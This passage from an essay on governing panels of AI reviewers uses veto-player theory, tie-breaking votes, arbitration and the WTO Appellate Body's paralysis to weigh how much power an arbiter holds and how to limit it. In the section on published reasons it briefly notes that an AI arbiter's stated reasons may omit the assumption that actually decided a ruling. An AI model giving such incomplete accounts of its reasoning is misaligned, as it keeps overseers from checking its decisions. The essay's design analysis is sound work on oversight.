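| A, D, B, E, C (10, 25, 40, 50, 60) | 4 of 5 | 25 to 50 days |
| A, B, C, F (10, 40, 60, 90) | 4 of 4 | 10 to 90 days |

When two of three reviewers can override the arbiter, it has almost no freedom, but the panel also hardly needs an arbiter, since the same majority could have set the period itself. An arbiter is most useful when the reviewers can't agree, which is also when they can't overrule it.

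The last row shows that adding reviewers to spread power can give the arbiter more of it. F's veto widens the arbiter's range of choices by 30 days, though a reviewer between A and C would not have widened it at all.

An arbiter may also be able to widen the range of rulings that will stand by choosing the grounds for its decision. Tsebelis points out that overturning a court's reading of a constitution usually takes more agreement than overturning its reading of an ordinary law. Suppose any two reviewers can replace an ordinary ruling, but changing the panel's founding charter takes all three. If the arbiter sets a 60-day period as a matter of ordinary law, A and B will soon shorten it. If it rules that the charter requires 60 days, C can block the change. In his earlier article on veto players, Tsebelis cautions that a court that always relied on the constitution would leave politicians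 with nothing to decide, and they might then reconsider its role.

### What courts have done with this freedom

The history of courts gives the theory some support. Tsebelis, citing a 1996 study by Jenna Bednar, John Ferejohn and Geoffrey Garrett, writes that the European Court of Justice made its most important decisions while governments needed unanimity to legislate, and that its role declined after qualified majority voting arrived in 1987. He also cites a 1995 comparison by Nicos Alivizatos, which found that judges were most active in countries with many veto players. His American examples are school desegregation and abortion, where the Supreme Court acted before the elected branches did.

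The European timing has another possible explanation. The court could establish only once that European law overrides national law, so by the late 1980s it may have had fewer landmark decisions left to make. The change in voting rules was also only a partial test of the theory. A qualified majority of governments could now rewrite an ordinary European law after a ruling they disliked, but changing the treaties still required all of them. The theory therefore predicts that the court would become more cautious about ordinary laws but remain as free as before to interpret the treaties.

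A later comparison of thirty democracies is consistent with Alivizatos's finding. In countries where the constitution was harder to amend, the highest court struck down a larger share of the sitting government's measures that came before it. The data covered only 2003 and did not include the judges' own preferences.

Research on individual European rulings is more divided. *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints* (Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla, 2008) concluded that the court was constrained both by the threat that governments would jointly override a ruling and by the threat that one government would ignore it. Critics who reanalysed the same data replied that the threat of override was not credible. They found that when governments did try to cancel the effects of a controversial ruling, the court carried on as before. *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty* (Larsson and Naurin,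 2016) then found a strong correlation between the court's rulings and the political signals it received, in a pattern that fits the override theory. It argues that cautious judges pay attention to these signals because they can't be sure how governments will react.

*Judicious judging* (Hermansen and Šadl, 2022) more directly challenges the theory that deadlock frees judges, which predicts that the court will be boldest when governments are most divided. The study examined 880 cases about the free movement of people that national courts referred to the European court between 1963 and 2017, and found the opposite. When governments were divided, the court gave narrower rulings and had more judges hear the cases. It ruled more broadly when an issue was prominent but caused little conflict. The same researchers' 2024 paper, *The European Court of Justice, an able and unwilling lawmaker*, extended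 the work to 920 judgments and again found fewer bold rulings when political support was uneven.

Their explanation is that overriding a ruling takes more effort than disobeying it. Governments have to agree and act together to override a ruling, but a single government can disobey one by doing nothing. Deeply divided governments may be unable to override anything, but some of them probably dislike any given ruling enough to ignore it. The court also depends on its reputation for standing above politics, and a bold ruling on a divisive question puts that reputation at risk.

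Public attention also seems to matter. *ECJ judges read the morning papers* (2018) describes how the court extended the rights of EU citizens against strong opposition from governments, and changed course only after free movement had become publicly controversial.

So the gridlock interval is the range of rulings an arbiter could make without being overruled, and a cautious arbiter may use only a small part of it. But expecting the same caution from an arbiter in an AI system would be risky. Judges hold back partly because they need other people to obey them, whereas if a ruling on the retention period goes straight to the computer that deletes the records, nobody gets a chance to disobey. The arbiter may also have no career or public standing to protect.

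### How often the tie-breaker decides

The power of an arbiter that acts only in ties also depends on how often ties occur. Suppose four reviewers vote on each request to search the phone data, and an outside arbiter decides when they split 2–2. If each reviewer is equally likely to approve or reject, independently of the others, there are 16 equally likely voting patterns. Six of them are 2–2 splits, so the arbiter decides 37.5% of cases.

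An outside tie-breaker on a panel of four reviewers has exactly the same power as an ordinary fifth member, because in both arrangements the side with at least three of the five votes wins. Either one's vote is *pivotal*, meaning that it changes the result, only when the other four split 2–2. Each of the four reviewers is pivotal in 37.5% of cases, the same share as the tie-breaker, so the tie-breaker has no more power than they do.

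The result is different if one of the four reviewers holds the *casting vote*, the right to break ties. This chair needs only one ally to win, so its vote is pivotal unless the other three all agree. Three independent reviewers agree a quarter of the time, so the chair is pivotal in 75% of cases. Each of the others is pivotal in 25%, when the remaining two both oppose the chair. *The flip side of power* notes more generally that when votes are random, a chair who breaks ties is pivotal more often than an ordinary voter.

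All these figures assume independent votes. If the reviewers' votes are related, the power of an outside tie-breaker can change a great deal:

| How the four reviewers vote | Cases the outside tie-breaker decides |
|---|---|
| Independently, each approving 90% of requests | 4.9% |
| Independently, each approving half | 37.5% |
| As two pairs of copies, each pair approving half, independently of the other | 50% |
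| As two pairs that always oppose each other | 100% |

A designer trying to be fair could easily create the situation in the last row. Suppose the legislature wants a balanced panel and appoints two reviewers that always side with privacy and two that always side with the police. Every vote ties, so the tie-breaker decides every request. Dismissing all four reviewers would change a result only where their arguments had influenced the tie-breaker.

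A larger panel wouldn't help. With 100 independent reviewers who each approve half of the requests, ties occur only about 8% of the time, but two fixed blocs of 50 tie every time. An odd number of reviewers removes the ties but gives the arbiter's power to the reviewer in the middle.

The United States once chose a president by a tie-breaking vote. After the disputed election of 1876, Congress created a commission of seven Republicans, seven Democrats and a fifteenth member, whom people expected to be David Davis, an independent Supreme Court justice. Davis became a senator instead, and Joseph Bradley, a Republican justice, took the seat. The commission awarded every disputed electoral vote to the Republican candidate, Rutherford Hayes, by eight votes to seven. Like Bradley, any of the other seven Republican members could have changed the result, but hardly anyone expected them to.

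Balance is therefore a poor guide to how widely a panel spreads power. A better measure would be how often the candidates split evenly on the trial cases they judge before joining the panel. A panel whose alliances shift from case to case leaves fewer decisions to the arbiter than one with two permanent camps, even if both look equally balanced.

### When a casting vote hurts its holder

In some votes, the right to break ties leads to its holder's least preferred result. Robin Farquharson described this *chairman's paradox* in 1969. It requires three voters, three options and preferences that form a cycle, like the reviewers' rankings of the packages that combined a storage period with a type of warrant. Suppose A now chairs the panel. Each reviewer votes for one package, the one with the most votes wins, and A's choice wins if there is a three-way tie.

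| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Strategic vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chair) | 30 days, routine | 45 days, judge | 45 days, routine | 30 days, routine |
| B | 45 days, judge | 45 days, routine | 30 days, routine | 45 days, routine |
| C | 45 days, routine | 30 days, routine | 45 days, judge | 45 days, routine |

If everyone simply voted for its favourite, there would be a three-way tie and A would get the 30-day package. But strategic reviewers would reason as follows:

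1. If B and C vote for the same package, A's vote makes no difference. If they vote for different packages, whatever A votes for wins. A therefore can't do better than to vote for its favourite, 30 days.
2. C can work this out. With A voting for 30 days, that package wins unless B and C unite behind another. C loses nothing by voting for its own favourite, 45 days with a routine warrant, and gains if B joins it.
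3. B can work out both votes. If B votes for its favourite, the three-way tie gives A the 30-day package, which B likes least. If B joins C, they win with B's second choice.

The result is 45 days with a routine warrant, which is A's last choice. A would have done better to give the casting vote away, because by the same reasoning the result would be A's second choice if C were the chair and A's favourite if B were.

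A might try to avoid this outcome by promising to vote for its second choice, 45 days with a judge's approval. If B believed the promise, B would vote for the same package and it would win. But once B had committed its vote, A could switch back to 30 days and, as chair, break the three-way tie in its own favor, so B has good reason not to believe the promise. An AI chair might solve this problem if the others could inspect its program and verify how it would vote.

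The paradox assumes that the reviewers know one another's rankings, vote once and at the same time, and make no deals. It also assumes that each votes strategically and expects the others to do so. Even then, theorists disagree about how firmly the result follows. Alós-Ferrer (2022), in *The Trembling Chairman Paradox*, shows that if voters only have to allow for small mistakes by the others, both the paradox and the chair getting its favourite are stable outcomes. Only the paradox survives a stricter test, which also assumes that the more a mistake would hurt a voter, the less likely the voter is to make it.

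People often don't vote this way. Granic and Wagner (2018), in *Where Power Resides in Committees*, had 96 students vote in groups of three with cyclic preferences. Each student took part in four votes, with new partners each time, and could earn, for example, 17, 12 or 7 euros depending on which option won. The theory predicts that the chair's favourite never wins, but it won 56% of the time. Only 37% of the votes followed the predicted pattern. The chair's favourite won 52% of votes even when the researchers chose the chair at random. When the chairs had earned the role by doing well in a word-coding task, one of the other members sided with them more often, at least at first, and lost money by doing so.

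An earlier version of the paper, *Tie-Breaking Power in Committees* (2017), attributes the chair's advantage largely to the members' limited strategic reasoning. AI reviewers might think further ahead than the students did, which would make the paradox more likely. But the paradox is less likely if the chair can keep its preferences secret. Granic's *The Bayesian chair voting game* shows that the chair can then get its favourite outcome, and reports that votes in a laboratory experiment closely matched the theory. Publishing each reviewer's value profile would therefore help the other reviewers against a powerful chair, and would also make it harder to bluff in negotiations.

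The paradox does little to answer the worry about arbiters. It concerns a chair who votes alongside the others on at least three options. On a yes-or-no question, nobody gains by voting strategically, so the casting vote can't backfire in this way. An outside arbiter free to set any period doesn't need anyone's vote. Holding a tie-breaking position can also be an advantage in other settings. *The flip side of power* analyses group projects that succeed only if enough members contribute. Except when nobody contributes, members whose help is indispensable do worse than the others, and those in a tie-breaking position can do better.

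### Hobbes and the last judge

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that nobody's reason is the correct standard by nature, so two people who disagree about a calculation must appoint an arbitrator and accept the arbitrator's decision. Otherwise they will come to blows or leave the matter undecided. Hobbes concluded that a state needs a sovereign whose judgement ends every dispute.

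He also saw that if this sovereign is restrained by law, whoever judges whether the sovereign has broken the law becomes a new sovereign. The new one needs a judge too, "and so continually without end". For the retention law, the legislature could appoint a second arbiter to hear appeals against the first, and a third to hear appeals against the second, but the last arbiter it appointed would still have the final say.

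One way to keep the arbiter from becoming too powerful is to arrange the checks in a circle. A court can strike down a minister's order, parliament can remove a judge, and voters can replace parliament, so each body answers to another and none is supreme on every question. Many constitutional states have divided power this way for generations, though Hobbes thought it would lead to civil war. But if the bodies disagree and none gives way, the dispute has no final answer, which is the problem the arbiter was supposed to solve.

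### The neutral king

The Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant tried to design an arbiter that would settle conflicts without governing. In *Principles of Politics* (1815), he separated the king's power from the ministers'. Ministers would govern, two chambers would legislate and judges would apply the law. The king would hold a "neutral power" to step in when these bodies clashed. He could dismiss ministers, dissolve the elected chamber, add members to the hereditary one, veto laws and pardon convicts. Constant thought the king would have no interest in helping one body defeat another, because his security depended on keeping them in balance.

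Constant's king mostly ends a deadlock by changing who takes part in it. An arbiter with similar powers over the retention law could not set the period at 50 days, but it could replace a reviewer, which might be nearly as good. If it replaced A with a reviewer whose ideal point was 35 days, the gridlock interval would shrink to 35–60 days, and the panel would then lengthen the 30-day rule without any ruling from the arbiter.

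Brazil put a version of this idea into practice. In 1823 Emperor Pedro I used troops to dissolve the assembly that was writing a constitution, and he issued his own the next year. Article 98 called the "moderating power" the key to the whole political organisation and gave it to the emperor alone. Article 99 exempted him from all legal responsibility. Article 101 let him appoint senators, choose and dismiss ministers, and dissolve the Chamber of Deputies if the safety of the state required it. Article 102 also made him head of the executive, which removed the separation on which Constant's design depended.

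His son, Pedro II, used this power in 1868 to bring the Conservatives into government. The Liberal prime minister resigned after the emperor chose a senator he opposed. The emperor asked the Conservatives to form a government, although the Liberals controlled the elected chamber, and then dissolved the chamber when it protested. The Conservatives won the next election overwhelmingly. Senator José Tomás Nabuco de Araújo had explained in a speech that July that the emperor could choose anyone to form a ministry, that the ministry ran the election, and that the election gave the ministry its majority.

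One argument for the emperor's role is that Brazilian governments almost always won the elections they organised, so without his interventions the party in office might have stayed there indefinitely. He used his power to let the parties take turns in office, and the system lasted until the monarchy fell in 1889. But the parties depended on his restraint, because no other body could stop him if he favoured one of them.

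### Schmitt against Kelsen

Two jurists argued over a similar question in the last years of Germany's Weimar Republic. In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), Carl Schmitt argued that courts should apply rules whose meaning is already clear. He held that whoever settles a dispute over meaning makes law, and that giving this task to judges would turn them into politicians. Schmitt borrowed Constant's idea of a neutral power and assigned that power to the German president. The whole people elected the president for seven years, and he could dissolve parliament and govern by decree in an emergency.

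Hans Kelsen, who had helped write Austria's constitution and served on its constitutional court, replied the same year in *Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* He agreed that constitutional judges exercise political power, but said that all judges have some discretion and differ from legislators only in degree. His main objection was that a guardian should not judge his own actions. The president used emergency powers, so he was one of the people most likely to violate the constitution. Kelsen also doubted that a president elected with the support of parties would stand above them.

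Kelsen warned in 1928 against constitutions that require judges to enforce vague ideals such as justice or equality, because the judges' freedom to interpret them could move power from parliament to the court. Telling an AI arbiter to choose a "proportionate" retention period would give it the same kind of freedom.

Events soon supported Kelsen's objection. In July 1932 President Paul von Hindenburg used his emergency powers to remove the government of Prussia, Germany's largest state, and Schmitt defended the takeover in court. In January 1933 Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler as chancellor, and a month later he signed a decree suspending basic civil liberties. But the courts were not strong guardians either. The German court that heard the Prussian case left the central government in control of most of Prussia's administration. In Austria, the government disabled the constitutional court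 by decree in 1933.

### An arbiter that only decides

Schmitt's president had emergency powers, and Brazil's emperor chose the ministers. An arbiter for AI systems might have no such powers, and its defenders can argue that an arbiter who can't start cases, enforce rulings or choose the panel isn't sovereign. Alexander Hamilton defended American judges this way in *The Federalist* No. 78 (1788), writing that courts control neither the army nor the budget and depend on the executive even to carry out their judgements.

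An arbiter that has to wait for a dispute can't take up whatever subject it likes. This limits its power, but only weakly if the reviewers disagree permanently, because disputes will keep arising. If C believes that the arbiter favours long storage, C can reject every compromise and wait for a ruling. The arbiter can even influence disputes that never reach it. If everyone expects it to choose 50 days, C has no reason to accept less, and A and B have no reason to accept more. The reviewers may as well write 50 into the law themselves, and a record of the arbiter's cases wouldn't show its influence.

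*Enforcing rulings.* Hamilton's argument is stronger here. Tsebelis calculates how much freedom deadlock gives courts, but he treats the result as an upper limit because he assumes that everyone obeys. In theory, the European Court of Human Rights has extraordinary freedom, because all 46 member states must agree to amend the European Convention on Human Rights to reverse an interpretation they dislike. But when the court ruled that Britain's ban on prisoners voting violated their rights, British authorities could still refuse to change the ban. A court that expects defiance may moderate its rulings to protect its reputation.

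This weakness can make an arbiter less fair, though. Tsebelis suggests that the human rights court may treat strong, determined states more gently than small, weak ones. The arbiter of the retention law would face a similar imbalance, because the police hold the records. They would gladly carry out a 60-day ruling, but they might delay or quietly evade a 10-day one. An arbiter that wanted the police to obey would have a reason to favour C.

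Automation would remove both this imbalance and the protection that disobedience provides. Some designs for governing AI agents already have software carry out decisions. If software deletes the records when the arbiter's deadline passes, the police can't evade a 10-day ruling, but nobody can refuse to carry out a dangerous ruling either. Hamilton's comparison then no longer holds, because the arbiter doesn't need another branch of government to carry out its rulings.

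*Choosing the panel.* An arbiter that could appoint reviewers could add extreme ones on both sides to widen the range in which its rulings are safe, or replace reviewers until the panel produced the result it wanted. Denying it this power prevents both, but doesn't narrow the existing range. With reviewers A, B and C, the arbiter can still choose anything from 10 to 60 days, even though it appointed none of them.

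An arbiter without these three powers is therefore much weaker than Hobbes's sovereign. It can't impose a 200-day period that all the reviewers oppose, declare an emergency or send in troops. It has power only over questions the reviewers disagree about, but those may be the ones people care about most. Its power grows if the legislature also assigns it other kinds of dispute, such as those over warrants, border checks and police drones. And if C's developer supplies the arbiter, that company can shape all of those decisions while the panel still appears to have three independent reviewers.

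## How can an arbiter's power be limited?

A designer can limit an arbiter by letting the reviewers override it, changing who serves, making its rulings expire or restricting the outcomes it may choose. Each limit has a drawback, usually slower or less certain rulings. If a limit lets one party stop the arbiter from working, the deadlock returns, as it did at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2019.

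### Override, rotation, expiry and published reasons

If any two of the three reviewers can overturn a ruling, B's 40 days is the only choice the arbiter can make without risking being overturned. But this rule also removes any protection the arbiter gave a minority. If the arbiter correctly rules that a proposal breaks privacy law, B and C can overturn the ruling and pass the proposal. Requiring all three votes to overturn a ruling on legality would prevent this, but it would give the arbiter a reason to call more proposals illegal.

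Drawing arbiters by lot removes the power that comes from deciding every case. Suppose the legislature keeps a pool of ten arbiters and draws three for each dispute, with the majority deciding. Someone who has corrupted two arbiters in the pool controls only 8 of the 120 possible panels, about 7%. This protection disappears if all ten arbiters run on the same AI model. Different panels may also decide similar disputes differently, which gives the loser a reason to try again. Rotating arbiters in a fixed order is worse than drawing lots in one respect, because C could hold back a dispute until a friendly arbiter's turn came.

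An arbiter can't settle a question permanently if its rulings expire. If a ruling that sets the period at 60 days lapses after two years and the period returns to 30, C can't keep it at 60 forever by vetoing every cut. However, A then has little reason to compromise, because it only has to wait, and the same dispute may come back every two years. Expiry also achieves little if each new arbiter follows the last one's ruling.

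When an arbiter publishes its reasons, it is harder for it to decide on hidden grounds, and other people can check whether it treats similar cases alike. Published reasons also tend to become precedents, however. An AI arbiter's stated reasons may leave out the assumption that decided the ruling, as they often did in Pan and colleagues' tests. A better check is to give the arbiter the same dispute with the reviewers' names swapped and see whether the ruling changes.

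### Choosing between final offers

*Final-offer arbitration* restricts what the arbiter can choose. Each side submits one proposal, and the arbiter must pick one of them unchanged. Major League Baseball in the United States settles salary disputes this way.

Suppose A and C submit offers, and the arbiter picks the one closer to its own preference of 40 days. If A offers 10 and C offers 55, C wins, because 55 is 15 days from 40 and 10 is 30 days from it. A could have won by offering 26, which is 14 days away. C could beat that with 53, A could beat 53 with 28, and so on until both offers are next to 40. An arbiter that splits the difference instead encourages A and C to make more extreme offers. It would choose 32.5 days if they offered 10 and 55, and A could bring that down to 27.5 by offering 0.

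But 40 days is exactly the number the arbiter preferred. Final-offer arbitration stops the arbiter from adding terms that nobody proposed, but if everyone knows its preference, the method doesn't reduce its influence over the number of days.

When the parties are unsure what the arbiter wants, their offers stay apart, as *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* shows. Trainor, in *Final-Offer Arbitration*, works out how far apart if the arbiter's preference follows a normal distribution (a bell curve):

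gap between the offers = √(2π) × σ ≈ 2.5σ

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the preference is. If the parties expect 40 days with a standard deviation of 6, A should offer about 32.5 and C about 47.5. Raising its offer by one day would increase A's chance of winning by about 3.3 percentage points. Since a win is worth 15 days to A, that gains it half a day on average. But A would also give up a day in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. With a standard deviation of 10, the best offers are about 25 days apart.

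An AI arbiter may be much easier to predict than a human one. If A and C can each run a copy of it, they can find out what it prefers before making their offers, and both will offer the outcome it most prefers. Choosing the arbiter at random after the offers are in would restore the uncertainty.

The method also disadvantages a reviewer that refuses on principle to compromise. If A won't offer more than 10 days, C can offer its ideal of 60 and still win.

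### Evidence from labour disputes

By 1981, twenty US states required arbitration when public employees and their employers could not agree on a contract (Bazerman and Farber, 1987, *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*). Ten of these states let the arbitrator choose any award (conventional arbitration), and ten required the arbitrator to choose between the two sides' final offers. Supporters of final-offer arbitration hoped that the threat of losing outright would make the parties settle by themselves, and Bazerman and Farber considered it well established that the threat had this effect.

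Later experiments suggest the opposite. *Alternative dispute resolution* (Dickinson, 2014) reviews controlled laboratory comparisons and reports consistently fewer voluntary settlements under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. Evidence from real disputes is mixed, partly because harder disputes may go to one procedure more than the other. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) also describes experiments with fewer disputes under conventional arbitration, though in most of them both sides had the same information.

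Overconfidence probably explains part of this. Negotiators in one experiment put their chance of winning at 68% on average, although only half of all final offers can win. People who expect to win have little reason to concede. Bazerman and Farber calculated that conventional arbitration leaves a wider range of deals that both sides should prefer to a ruling than final-offer arbitration does, so it takes more overconfidence to make talks fail. This did not match the settlement rates they knew of in 1987, but it matches the later experiments.

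A common objection to arbitration is that the parties come to depend on it. The US labour secretary Willard Wirtz complained in 1963 that it gave bargainers an "easy and habit-forming release" from hard bargaining. In a 1998 experiment that Dickinson describes, pairs who had failed to agree became less likely to fail again, but arbitration weakened this learning effect. *Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* cites field evidence that disputes become more common when they cost the parties less. This is a particular worry with AI arbiters, which can rule in seconds at almost no cost. A legislature might have to slow arbitration down deliberately or limit how often each reviewer can ask for it.

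Dickinson's preferred remedy is a non-binding recommendation before the ruling. In experiments, such a recommendation brought the two sides closer and reduced disputes, even when the arbitrator later ignored it completely. For the retention law, an independent adviser could recommend 42 days and give the reviewers a week to settle before the arbiter took the case.

### The World Trade Organization's empty court

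An arbiter also has less power if separate bodies appoint it, choose the reviewers and enforce its rulings. Ruan and Zhang partly separate powers in this way in their design for governing AI agents. Their human adjudicators can read the full record of what the agents did but can't start legislation or run the software. But when powers are separated this way, any of the bodies can cripple the arbiter by refusing to do its part.

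This happened to the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. It has seats for seven judges, and three of them decide each case. Their rulings take effect unless every member country, including the winner, agrees to reject them, so they are almost impossible to overturn. But the countries appoint judges by consensus, so any one country can block appointments until fewer than three judges remain and the body can no longer decide cases.

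USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) sets out the US government's complaints about the WTO's appeal judges. The rules allow at most 90 days for an appeal, but from 2011 the judges routinely took longer, sometimes more than a year. Some judges kept deciding cases after their terms ended. The judges also gave opinions on questions they did not need to answer, and told lower panels to follow their past rulings unless there were "cogent reasons" not to.

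Other WTO members had filed 155 disputes against the United States, more than against any other country, and by some counts up to 90% of those pursued led to a finding against it. Defenders of the judges blame vague treaties and a lack of resources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*.

USTR also blames the judges for the failure of trade negotiations, because countries could try to win in court what they had not won by negotiating. Veto-player theory suggests that failed negotiations also gave the judges a lot of freedom, because members that can't agree on new rules can't correct a ruling they dislike. Acting alone, the United States could not overturn a ruling but could block the appointment of judges, which it began doing in 2017.

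The WTO has not guaranteed a binding decision with a right of appeal since 11 December 2019, according to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. A country that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and the panel's ruling then never becomes binding. The United States did this in February 2026 in a case about its tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

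On November 24, 2026, 132 WTO members proposed filling the Appellate Body's seats for the 102nd time. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States refused again, citing 56 examples of overreach. It would not accept a fully working Appellate Body while members were still discussing reform. One idea in those discussions is to make the panels' reports final, which would end the deadlock by abolishing appeals.

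Some members have set up a substitute, the *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020), under which three arbitrators, chosen by rotation from a pool of ten, hear each appeal. Several of its terms address the American complaints. The arbitrators may decide only issues that the parties raise and the case requires, and they need the parties' consent to take longer than 90 days. All ten receive the documents and may discuss the case, which reduces the inconsistency that rotation can cause but could also let a shared view become precedent.

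The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) lists 34 participants in the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), including China, Japan and the EU but not the United States. The MPIA produced its first award in December 2022 and its second, on China's enforcement of intellectual property rights, in July 2025. Pauwelyn (2023) describes the procedure behind the first in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to stay closed for years and call the MPIA a stop-gap "among the willing". It can't help Brazil, which asked in November for a panel on new American tariffs, because the United States could still appeal a Brazilian win to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

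The substitute's participants also choose arbitrators by consensus, so each has a veto. But the text sets no date on which an arbitrator must leave, so if the participants can't agree, the old pool would apparently stay in place. Appellate Body seats, by contrast, become vacant when members' terms end. A legislature that wants to limit an arbiter without paralysing it therefore has to decide what happens if no successor is agreed. If the old arbiter stays, those who like its rulings can block a successor. Drawing a name by lot after 60 days would avoid both prolonged vacancies and blocked successors, although someone would still have to compile the list of candidates.

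### Different rules for different decisions

A country may need quick decisions in one area and stable rules in another, and Tsebelis argues that the same arrangement of veto players can't provide both. One solution is *compartmentalisation*, or using different decision rules for different matters. Ordinary American laws need the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, but an independent agency sets monetary policy without them. Scandinavian countries add veto players when they set pay, because employers, employees and the government negotiate it together.

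For AI reviewers, the rule could depend on the act and the type of dispute. Acts that nobody can undo should need more approvals, and temporary measures should need fewer when delay does harm. Tests or a majority vote can settle many factual disputes, but people who answer to voters should settle disputes about values. The following table is only an illustration of how a legislature might combine these principles.

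| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Does delay do harm? | Facts or values? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock records after a bombing so that nobody deletes or reads them | Yes | Yes, a lot | Mostly facts | Any one reviewer can order it for seven days, and two can renew it |
| Destroy records that a trial might need | No | Very little | Both | All three must approve, and the records stay locked until they do |
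| Certify that a storage system is secure | Yes | Some | Facts | Two of three decide after an outside test |
| Change the 30-day period | Mostly | Little | Values | Parliament chooses one reviewer's final offer, which expires after two years |

One reviewer is enough to lock records because a mistaken lock only keeps unread data for another week. The table omits acts that are both urgent and impossible to undo, such as shooting at a car that the police have located by phone. For these, the legislature would have to decide in advance whether it is worse to require three approvals, which could give an attacker time to kill people, or only one, which could get an innocent driver killed.

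### Who decides which rule applies?

A person or system has to decide which rule applies to each case, and whoever does so can often determine the result. Suppose C wants to keep the location records of everyone who attended a protest. C can order this alone if the request counts as an emergency, but parliament decides if it counts as a change to the retention period.

Which category an action belongs in is open to argument. C might say that a search is reversible because the police can delete their copy, and A might reply that deleting it won't make the police forget where someone spent the night.

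The same problem arose at the WTO, whose members let the Appellate Body review questions of law but not of fact. According to the US Trade Representative, the judges expanded their own power by treating the meaning of a country's domestic law as a question of law. In Ruan and Zhang's design, the adjudication branch sets the threshold at which software freezes an agent's work, so the adjudicators have some control over which cases reach them.

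A legislature can reduce this power by defining the categories using features that are easy to check, such as whether a request would delete anything, though people will still word their requests to fit the category they want. When the category is in doubt, the legislature could apply whichever rule requires more approvals. This would stop C from passing off a policy change as an emergency, but A could then get its veto back by disputing the category of every request. Locking the records while the reviewers argue would at least prevent evidence from being lost during the delay.

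Another approach is to make the fast categories hardly worth abusing. If C successfully argues that its request about the protesters is an emergency, it gets only seven days of records that nobody can read. It can't renew the order, or issue a new one for the same records, without another reviewer's support.

The legislature could also have someone drawn by lot classify each case, with no say in the result. That person would still have power, but only to choose among rules the legislature had already limited. A court could later check a random sample of cases to see whether similar requests from A and C had been put in the same category.
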